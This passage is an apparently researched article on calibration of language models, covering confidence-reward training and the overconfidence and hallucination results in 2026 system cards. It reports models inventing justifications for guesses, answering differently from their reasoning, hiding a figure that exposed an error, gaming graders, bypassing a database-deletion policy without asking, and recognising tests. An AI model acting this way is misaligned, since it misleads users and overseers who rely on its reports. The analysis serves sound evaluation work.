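| Qwen3 8B, RL-ARC | 66.1% | 0.15 | 51.6% | 0.17 |
| Llama 8B, correctness only | 59.5% | 0.35 | 40.5% | 0.53 |
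| Llama 8B, RLCR | 52.1% | 0.29 | 42.1% | 0.28 |
| Llama 8B, RL-ARC | 56.7% | 0.25 | 43.3% | 0.19 |

RLCR reduced mathematics accuracy by more than seven points for the Llama model, which its developers had trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and by less than one point for Qwen3 8B. On new tasks, RLCR produced higher accuracy than correctness-only training for two of the three models, so the loss appears mainly on the trained task.

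RL-ARC has the model state two confidences, one in its answer, $q$, and one in its reasoning, $s$. Its reward is the RLCR reward minus a penalty. If the answer is right, the penalty is proportional to $(q - s)^2$, which discourages high confidence in an answer when confidence in the reasoning is low. If the answer is wrong, the penalty is proportional to $s^2$. RL-ARC recovered much of the accuracy that RLCR had lost and had a lower calibration error for every model.

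Part of that improvement may come from a general push towards lower confidence, because with both penalties the reward is no longer a proper scoring rule. For example, if both penalties had a weight of 0.5, a model that is right 60% of the time would earn the most reward by stating 54% confidence in its answer and 32% in its reasoning. This bias helps on new tasks, where the models are overconfident, but would hurt a model that was already calibrated.

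Two of Lee and Lee's results are consistent with this explanation. When they tested the penalties separately on Qwen2.5 7B, the penalty for wrong answers lowered calibration error on new tasks from 0.20 to 0.15, while the penalty for right answers left it at 0.21. The AUROC on those tasks was 0.54 with both RLCR and RL-ARC, only slightly better than chance. The model's confidence was closer to its accuracy on average, but it still barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC was higher for Qwen3 8B, at 0.69 with RL-ARC and 0.66 with RLCR.

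### Repairing a model after preference training

These methods change the reward during reinforcement learning. Xiao and colleagues instead recalibrate a model after preference training, because outsiders usually have only the finished version. Their method, calibration-aware fine-tuning, trains the model with log loss on multiple-choice answers. This corrects its token probabilities but doesn't train it to state a confidence.

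Xiao and colleagues divide models into two groups by an accuracy threshold, the highest accuracy that any perfectly calibrated version of the model can reach. Below it, a model is "calibratable", meaning that training can remove its calibration error without reducing accuracy. Above it, some calibration error must remain, so developers have to trade accuracy against calibration. The researchers find that preference-trained models usually fall below the threshold.

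Xiao and colleagues use a different method for each group. For calibratable models, fine-tuning on the answers alone is enough. To raise accuracy further, they also train the model to predict the question text. They expect this to take the model past the threshold, so they add a penalty that pulls its confidence towards the accuracy measured in each confidence bin. The table shows results on 2,000 test questions from the three datasets used in training.

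| Model | ECE after preference training | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, answers only | ECE, with questions and penalty | Accuracy after preference training | Accuracy, answers only | Accuracy, with questions and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Tulu | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.090 | 62.3% | 64.1% | 83.4% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.047 | 43.4% | 44.8% | 60.2% |
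| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.099 | 62.1% | 66.1% | 85.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.098 | 63.3% | 65.1% | 83.0% |

Training on answers alone lowered the calibration error and slightly raised accuracy for all four models, as the theory predicts for the calibratable group. This training also mostly preserved the effects of preference training. GPT-4 preferred the models' new replies to their original ones in 46% to 62% of comparisons.

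The results were less impressive on ARC-Challenge, a fourth dataset not used in training. Temperature scaling, which needs far less work, gave an error as low as fine-tuning for Llama and a lower one for Vicuna, but fine-tuning was clearly better for OLMo 2 and Mistral. The large accuracy gains in the last column also mostly disappeared. Llama's accuracy rose by only about two points, which suggests that most of the gain was specific to the training sources.

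The boundary between the two groups is less strict than the theory implies, because a model at any level of accuracy can reach an ECE of zero by always giving its overall accuracy as its confidence. The threshold is better understood as a limit on what a particular network learns in training than as a mathematical barrier. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how to calculate it for a given network, so developers can't tell in advance which group a model belongs to. The experiments also used only multiple-choice questions.

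### Use by developers

At least one model developer has studied these rewards. Wu and five colleagues all work with ByteDance Seed, the AI research team of the Chinese company that owns TikTok. But they trained an Alibaba model, so their results don't show that ByteDance uses the method for its own products.

*Narrow Decision Models* reports that the developer TypeSafe post-trained its model Jev with what it calls reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions. The details aren't public, so outsiders can't tell whether the reward is a proper scoring rule. None of the papers discussed here names a frontier developer that trains its released models with such a reward, and the training steps that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic described up to 2025 don't include one.

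One obstacle is that a scoring rule works only when answers can be marked right or wrong. That is simple for mathematics or trivia, but much of preference training concerns requests such as drafting a letter or giving advice, which have no answer key. Developers could add the reward to training on checkable tasks, but they would still need a reward model for the rest. None of these experiments ran preference training after the scoring-rule reward, so it is unknown whether the improvement would last under a reward model that scores confident answers higher.

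Some developers may already have found a way to improve stated confidence. On BeyondAIME, Wu and colleagues found that the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5 and o4-mini rose clearly with their stated confidence, while the accuracy of the other frontier models hardly varied with it. The test can't show whether this came from a special reward, the models' reasoning or some other part of OpenAI's training.

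## What the system cards of 2026 report

The GPT-4 report compared calibration before and after post-training, but this did not become standard practice. In a September 2026 paper, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed nine technical reports and system cards, covering OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemma 3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V3.2, Meta's Llama 3, Alibaba's Qwen3, and OLMo 3. All nine report results on dozens of capability and safety tests, but none reports calibration.

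The two researchers call their review an illustration, not a complete survey, and say they may have missed isolated cases. Only three of the nine documents date from 2026 (those for GPT-5.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash), and the Llama 3 report is from 2024. The researchers last consulted the Sonnet 4.6 card on 23 May 2026, a few days before Anthropic published its card for Claude Opus 4.8 and two months before the one for Claude Opus 5. The honesty sections of those two cards fit the pattern, since they contain no calibration error, Brier score or reliability diagram. But they include tests called "Overconfidence" and many counts of wrong answers and abstentions, some of which come fairly close to measuring calibration.

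### What the counts can measure

Abstention is itself a signal of confidence, so a developer that counts abstentions has recorded whether the model was sure enough to answer.

The counts supply half of a very coarse reliability diagram with two bins, one for the questions a model answered and one for those it declined. They show how often the attempted answers were right, but not how often the model would have been right on the questions it declined, and they give no confidence figure for either bin.

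Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions, gets 50 right and 10 wrong, and declines the other 40. If it would have got only 2 of those 40 right, its caution was well judged. If it would have got 24 right, it withheld almost a third of the correct answers it could have given. Its net score, right answers minus wrong ones, is 40 in both cases. A developer can estimate how many of the declined questions the model would have got right by telling it to guess, as Kalai and colleagues did with Claude Opus 4.5.

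A proper calibration figure would take little more work. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that the standard metrics need only a confidence and a right-or-wrong grade for each answer, and they attribute the omission to convention, not difficulty. For example, Anthropic lists Humanity's Last Exam among the capability tests in its cards for both Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and the exam's organizers already ask for a confidence with every answer in their own prompt.

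### Claude Opus 4.8: fewer wrong answers, more abstentions

In its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, dated 28 May 2026, Anthropic says it trains Claude to answer accurately when it is confident, decline when it is not, and avoid inventing facts or sources or claiming abilities it lacks. This is more specific than the aim in Claude's constitution, but Anthropic doesn't say what reward teaches Claude when to answer and when to decline. It also doesn't say how confident Claude has to be before it answers, so a model that answers at 51% confidence and one that waits for 90% could both be following the rule.

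The same card reports that training the previous model, Opus 4.7, in business skills and in resisting hostile agents had inadvertently contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty. Anthropic removed this training for Opus 4.8. In a simulated retail business, Opus 4.8 behaved better than Opus 4.7 but made less money, because it fell for scams more easily and negotiated worse deals. GPT-4's loss of calibration was also a side effect of training for other goals, but Anthropic traced the problem in Opus 4.7 to particular training, while OpenAI published nothing that would allow this for GPT-4.

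Anthropic calls factual hallucination "a knowledge-calibration problem" and measured it in Opus 4.8 with four sets of questions, which the model had to answer without web search or other tools. Three of them (100Q-Hard, SimpleQA Verified and AA-Omniscience) had appeared in the Opus 4.5 card. The fourth, Google's ECLeKTic, has questions from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of twelve languages, and Google translated each question into the other eleven. To answer a translated question, a model must use a fact it learned in another language.

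Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of wrong answers on all four sets among the six Claude models tested. Anthropic says this was mainly because the model abstained more, rather than because it knew more. Opus 4.8's net score was higher than those of Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.5 on every set, but about the same as Opus 4.7's. The differences between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 were not statistically significant.

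Opus 4.8 had about the same net score as Opus 4.7 but gave fewer wrong answers, so it must also have given fewer correct ones. It is therefore the better model only for users who think a wrong answer does more harm than a correct answer does good. Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model, had the highest net score on every set because it gave more correct answers.

Comparing scores between cards is less reliable than comparing them within one card. For the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic used only the ECLeKTic questions in their original language, while later cards include the translations. ECLeKTic scores from the Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 cards therefore aren't directly comparable.

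Anthropic also measures how closely Claude follows its constitution. An investigator model sets up scenarios based on 40 parts of the constitution, and Opus 4.7 scores each of about 1,000 transcripts on 15 dimensions from −3 to +3. The honesty dimension covers whether the model is truthful, calibrated, non-deceptive, non-manipulative and willing to speak frankly. Opus 4.8 scored best, or statistically tied for best, on all 15 dimensions. But we can learn little about any one quality from a single score for all five, and a grader can't judge calibration from one transcript, because calibration is a property of many answers taken together.

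### The overconfidence test

The test that Anthropic calls "Overconfidence" concerns command-line tools, which are programs that people run by typing instructions. Anthropic asks the model for the exact command for a tool that was not in its training data. The Opus 4.8 card has two versions:

- In the version without tools, the model has no way to find the answer, and the right response is to say that it doesn't know.
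- In the version with a misleading example, the user quotes a colleague's command that is subtly wrong. The right response is to check the command with the tools provided, and the wrong one is to confirm it.

Opus 4.8 came close to a perfect score on both, and Anthropic reports a more than tenfold improvement over Opus 4.7.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense distinguish two kinds of uncertainty, which helps in interpreting this test. Some uncertainty comes from the question, for instance when several answers are valid, and more knowledge would not remove it. Other uncertainty comes from what the model doesn't know. They recommend that the model abstain in the first case, and look things up or be trained further in the second. The two versions of Anthropic's test show that the right response to missing knowledge also depends on whether the model can look things up, since a model that can't should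 abstain.

The test measures whether a model is careful in one situation. It doesn't collect confidence estimates and compare them with success rates, so it can't show whether a model that says "I'm fairly sure" about a command is right fairly often.

People who tried Opus 4.8 before its release still complained that it was overconfident and too argumentative about factual claims. Earlier snapshots (versions of the model saved during training) had drawn complaints of too much hedging, so this part of training may have overcorrected. Anthropic judged that nothing in the informal feedback seriously contradicted its test results. In another chapter of the card, Anthropic describes five cases in which Opus 4.8 fell short of a human researcher, and labels two as fabrication and three as ignoring a correction.

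### Claude Opus 5: more right answers and more wrong ones

Two months later, Anthropic shifted the balance back towards answering. Anthropic published its system card for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026 and gives the model a net score of 0.49 on the public questions of AA-Omniscience. That is between Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. (Mythos 5 shares a system card with Claude Fable 5, at that time the most capable Claude model on general release.)

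Anthropic adds that Opus 5's accuracy is 11% higher than Opus 4.8's, that its rate of wrong answers is 6% higher, and that it abstains less often than earlier Opus models.

If these are percentage points, Opus 5 answers 17 more questions per hundred than Opus 4.8. If the two models otherwise did equally well, Opus 5 got 11 of those 17 right, or about 65%. These additional answers would be less reliable than its answers overall, because its net score of 0.49, with at least 6 wrong answers per hundred questions, implies that it is right on between 75% and 90% of the questions it attempts.

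Whether this is progress depends on how heavily the user penalizes wrong answers. Opus 5 scores higher than Opus 4.8 as long as the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 1.8 times the credit for a right one. At a penalty of 3 times the credit, it scores 7 points lower. Anthropic fairly summarizes the model as more accurate but slightly more prone to hallucinate. It has not said which penalty it trains for, which leaves open how to weigh the two changes.

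The honesty section of the Opus 5 card also has fewer tests than its predecessor. A dash in the table means the section reports no such test.

| Test | Opus 4.8 card, May 2026 | Opus 5 card, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions without web search | Four sets | One set, AA-Omniscience |
| False premises in a question | Factual and scientific versions | – |
| Missing tools or attachments | Two sets of 500 prompts | – |
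| Contradicting its own belief under pressure (MASK) | Yes | Yes |
| Summary of a failed coding session | Yes | – |
| Flawed data in an analysis | Yes | Yes |
| Unfamiliar command-line tool | With and without tools | With documentation only |
| Careless investigation | Tracing misleading code | Diagnosing a failing job |

Some of these tests had little left to measure, since Opus 4.8 had already made no errors on the flawed-data test or on tracing misleading code. But the missing tests also include the version of the overconfidence test that required the model to say "I don't know", which was the version most closely related to calibration.

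For MASK, Anthropic first finds out what the model believes, then pushes it with a prompt to say otherwise. Opus 5 contradicted itself slightly more often than Sonnet 5 and Mythos Preview, and less often than the other Claude models in the comparison. A confidently mistaken model can pass MASK, as it can the false-premise test, so the result shows little about overconfidence.

Anthropic's test of careless investigation shows how caution can look like good judgment. The model has to find out why a computing job is failing, with evidence that wrongly points to one machine, and the correct behaviour is always to leave that machine alone. Opus 4.7 scored higher than Mythos 5, but Anthropic explains that it was only more reluctant to act, not more thorough. Opus 5 got every problem right, which on this test alone could come from either reluctance or thoroughness. An abstention count has the same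 weakness when nobody checks what the model would have answered.

### Confident answers in the training transcripts

For the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic reviewed the model's behaviour during reinforcement learning. It used Opus 4.8 to summarize about 1.5 million training episodes from the final phase, across thousands of kinds of task. Various Claude models then read about 400 transcripts in full, and people examined the notable claims. Anthropic reports finding "a surprising number of cases" in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure about, or gave a different answer from the one it had settled on.

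The model writes out its reasoning before it replies, so Anthropic could compare the two. In one example, the model had to work out from a flat pattern how the markings on a cube would line up after folding. In its reasoning, it guessed that such puzzles usually have the answer B, and chose B because the pattern was unclear. In its reply, it said that only one option kept the diagonals consistent at the shared edges, though it had never done that analysis. Most cases of this kind involved mathematics.

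More rarely, the model's final answer differed from the one it had reached in its reasoning. Most of these cases were numerical answers to questions about estimates or reading figures. In one, the model was asked how likely a piece of software was to compile. It repeatedly settled on 0.85 in its reasoning, then answered 0.82 without explanation. The difference is small, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to use the model's stated confidence, because the answer was itself a probability.

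A reward for correct answers explains only part of the cube example. If the reward depended only on the letter, guessing was better than declining, which could earn nothing. But "B, but this is a guess" would have earned the same reward, so the reward doesn't explain the invented justification. One possible cause is that reward models score confident text higher, as Leng and colleagues found. Another is that the model learned from many worked solutions that an answer normally comes with an argument. Anthropic's description isn't enough to tell which applies.

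Anthropic reports the pattern in "a surprising number" out of more than a million episodes but gives no rate, so it could be one in fifty or one in five thousand. Its review relied on summaries written by another Claude model, which may have missed or overstated cases. The transcripts also come from training, when the model was still being rewarded and corrected, so they are not a sample of what users see.

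Anthropic found a similar case outside training while monitoring its internal use. A multiple-choice question asked for a company's net working capital (its short-term assets minus its short-term debts). The model calculated 3,300, which was not an option. It then guessed at the answer key, chose J, and reported about $3,600. It left out the total for short-term debts because that figure would have exposed the inconsistency. Anthropic found misleading answers at least this serious in fewer than 0.01% of monitored replies.

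Anthropic had earlier found similar behavior when it reviewed the training of Opus 4.8. In about 0.1% of episodes, the model speculated about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the task. Some of those cases involved an answer that the model's own reasoning had shown to be wrong or that the model had never derived.

In the cube example, the model's reasoning included a statement of low confidence that its reply left out. This matters for calibration because a developer could compare the doubt in a model's reasoning with the doubt it expresses to users, without needing the model's token probabilities. None of the measures in the honesty section makes this comparison.

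### Why a saturated test and users' complaints can both be right

Opus 5 scored almost the maximum on the command-line overconfidence test, better than every earlier Claude model. Yet the first theme Anthropic lists from its internal testers is overconfident and unsupported claims, sometimes based on data the model had made up and often followed by "theatrical retractions". External testers reported the same pattern.

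The two results measure different things. The test presents a single situation in which the danger is visible, with an unfamiliar tool, a doubtful example and documentation within reach. Someone who uses the model for an afternoon of data analysis gives it hundreds of chances to make a claim, mostly with nothing in the prompt to suggest that it should check. If the model checked the documentation 99 times out of 100 in the test but made one unsupported claim in every 50 replies during long sessions, its score would be nearly perfect, yet a person who read 100 replies a day would see about two unsupported claims daily.

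Session length probably matters too. In the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic describes its diligence tests, including this one, as simple "toy" evaluations with short prompts, and says they are less predictive of behavior in long sessions, where Claude is most likely to fail in these ways. The test also ends once the model has checked or not checked the command, so it can't detect a confident claim that the model withdraws ten messages later, after the user has acted on it.

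Some of the complaints may also have a more favorable explanation. Anthropic found that Opus 5 was much better than recent models at disclosing its own bad or careless work, though sometimes too dramatically. Users notice mistakes more easily when a model admits them, so they may complain more. But this can't explain the unsupported claims that came before the retractions.

The testers' other complaints suggest that the model was cautious in the wrong places. Some said it kept rechecking answers it had already verified, especially at high effort settings, while others said it investigated too little. A model can do both, just as GPT-4 could hedge too much in conversation and be overconfident in its exam answers.

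Anthropic had internal measurements of confident claims that the model later retracted, but did not publish the figures in its account of pilot use. The measurements suggested that the pattern was more frequent than usual. Before releasing the card, Anthropic asked Claude Mythos 5 to compare a near-final draft of the alignment chapter with the company's internal discussions. In its review, Claude Mythos 5 described the chapter as honest overall but criticized the section on pilot use for understating these measurements. Anthropic called the criticism broadly reasonable, revised the chapter, and said that it plans to develop new metrics and scenarios for measuring overconfidence. It did not say whether these will compare confidence with accuracy, which the present test does not do.

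A model's review of its developer's report on another model is weak assurance on its own. In this case, though, the model made a specific criticism that the company accepted, and most outside readers could not have made it without access to the internal measurements.

### What the model's internal state shows

Anthropic also looked for signs of uncertainty inside the network, using a natural language autoencoder, which translates the network's activity at each token into a short description in words. A Claude-based investigator applied this tool to transcripts that other monitoring had flagged as concerning. It searched for places where the internal state didn't match the model's reasoning or contained more than its visible text. Claude then grouped the findings, and people reviewed the groups.

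One of the six main themes was "fabrication awareness". When Opus 5 invented facts, its internal state represented the content as a fabrication. If that is right, the model had the information it needed to hedge or decline while it was writing. This is consistent with earlier research that found signals of accuracy inside a network that were missing from its stated confidence.

In one task, a policy blocked the model from deleting rows from a database. The model used a workaround without asking, and the decoded descriptions suggested that it believed the user had already approved the deletion, though no approval appears in the transcript. A monitor that searched for a sense of fabrication would catch a fact the model sensed it was inventing, but it would miss this error because the model's internal state was wrong too.

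The evidence has several limits. Most of the transcripts came from an early snapshot, not the released model. Monitoring had already flagged all of them, so they show that the pattern exists but not how common it is. The autoencoder's descriptions are model-generated text and may be wrong. Building a useful detector would require knowing what share of fabrications come with this internal sign and what share of true statements also trigger it. Without the second figure, a developer who trained the model to decline whenever the sign appeared might lose many correct answers.

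### OpenAI's cards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration result in OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5. Independent figures show why one would have been useful. Artificial Analysis, the company behind AA-Omniscience, gave GPT-5.5 an accuracy of 57% and a "hallucination rate" of 86%, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't get right. That works out at about 37 wrong answers and 6 abstentions per hundred questions, and a net score of about 20.

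On the same measure, Claude Opus 4.7 had a hallucination rate of 36% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had a rate of 50%. When GPT-5.5 didn't know an answer, it guessed far more often than either. Anthropic's 0.49 for Opus 5 is not strictly comparable, because Anthropic ran the test itself on the public questions. Developers can be compared only because an outside company gave several models the same test.

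For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on 3 September 2026, OpenAI collected ChatGPT conversations that users of its earlier models had flagged as containing factual errors, and removed identifying details. It then measured how often a new model's reply contains any factual error and how often it repeats the flagged one. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was much less likely to repeat the flagged ones. The improvement was greatest at the settings that allow the least time for reasoning. OpenAI shows the rates only in a chart.

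This test avoids the main weakness of SimpleQA, whose short trivia questions are unlike most of what people ask. But it doesn't measure abstention or confidence. The share of replies with any error also depends on reply length. If each claim has a 2% chance of being wrong, a reply with 10 claims contains an error 18% of the time and one with 20 claims 33% of the time. A model can therefore improve its score by saying less, even if its claims are no more reliable.

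OpenAI's choice of conversations can also favor a new model because the test, like Anthropic's 100Q Hard, is built from older models' mistakes. OpenAI warns that the absolute rates in this test are much higher than in normal use, but the bias also affects comparisons between models, to the extent that the flagged errors came from the older one. Anthropic explicitly warns of this bias in the Opus 4.8 card. It built its test of unavailable tools from prompts on which Opus 4.6 failed, so Opus 4.6 scores worse on it than it should.

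Two further tests in the Astra card check whether the model admits what it couldn't do. In one, OpenAI gives the model coding tasks chosen to tempt it into false reports, such as claiming to have verified something. At the highest reasoning level, GPT-5.6 Sol made misleading statements about four times as often as Astra. In the other, the task needs a web search but the search tool is unavailable, and Sol failed to mention this about ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI ran both tests without the instructions its products normally include to discourage this behaviour.

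A test with a broken search tool, like OpenAI's test of GPT-5 with missing images, has a clear right answer, so it measures one kind of honesty well. But a model can admit that it couldn't search and still be far too confident in the answer it gives from memory.

OpenAI's system card for Astra describes training that works through many examples of how the principles in the company's Model Spec apply to real situations and that penalizes cheating and unauthorized actions. The card's account of alignment training describes no reward for accurate confidence.

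OpenAI found that Astra can control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. In its training review, Anthropic discovered the cube puzzle guess only because the model had written down its doubt. If models learn to leave such doubts out, developers will find fewer cases of hidden uncertainty, even if just as many exist. Anthropic's results on this are mixed, since Opus 5's reasoning reflected its behaviour more faithfully than Opus 4.8's but was harder to read.

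### Criticism of the tests

Outside critics of these cards question the graders as well as the missing metric. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that when one model scores another, a badly calibrated judge biases the rankings and the reported improvements. Anthropic relies heavily on model judges. It used Mythos 5 to score Opus 5 in a broad audit of about 3,200 simulated investigations, and Opus 4.7 to score Opus 4.8 on honesty.

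Anthropic tested whether its models favor transcripts they are told Claude wrote. It had them score transcripts that all came from the same weaker model, attributing some to Claude and others to another AI. Opus 4.7 gave the transcripts attributed to Claude up to 0.4 points more on a ten-point scale, and Opus 4.8 showed no measurable preference. The results are reassuring about favoritism, but the test doesn't measure whether a judge is too sure of its verdicts. The risk of overconfidence is smaller for factual questions with a reference answer than for open transcripts, where the judge has to decide whether a claim was justified.

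Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tested Opus 5 before its release, showed it pairs of real transcripts and synthetic imitations of them. Opus 5 picked out the real one 95% of the time, compared with 86% for Opus 4.8 and 72% for Opus 4.7. The institute concluded that it couldn't be confident that good results in its tests for sabotage of safety research would carry over to real use. The same doubt applies to an honesty test involving an invented colleague with a faulty command. Opus 5 mentioned less often than other recent Claude models that it was being tested, but Anthropic's analysis of its internal state found signs that it was sometimes thinking about a grader without saying so.

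The institute's tests also give an outside measure of how often models' replies disagree with their reasoning. When the institute placed models in the middle of an attempt to compromise safety research, the two disagreed in 1.6% of cases for Opus 5, 5.4% for Opus 4.8 and 15.6% for Mythos 5. This suggests that Opus 5 hides less than its predecessors in that setting. The result is compatible with the finding from the training transcripts, which concerned ordinary puzzles and mathematics where the model had a reason to guess.

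Saturated tests attract criticism too. In *GPT 5.5*, a review of that model's card, the blogger thezvi objected to OpenAI's test of prompt injection (hidden instructions in a web page or file, meant to take control of a model). The previous model had scored 99.8%, which thezvi considers far too high for a realistic test, and OpenAI did not describe exactly what the test measured. GPT-5.5 scored 96.3%. The complaint concerns security rather than honesty, but it applies equally to an overconfidence test on which the best model has almost reached the maximum.

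Six days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI added a warning that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Those tests mostly check whether a model respects restrictions, and counting failures is a reasonable way to measure that. Overconfidence is harder to count, because a single confident mistake proves little and only a comparison over many answers can reveal it.
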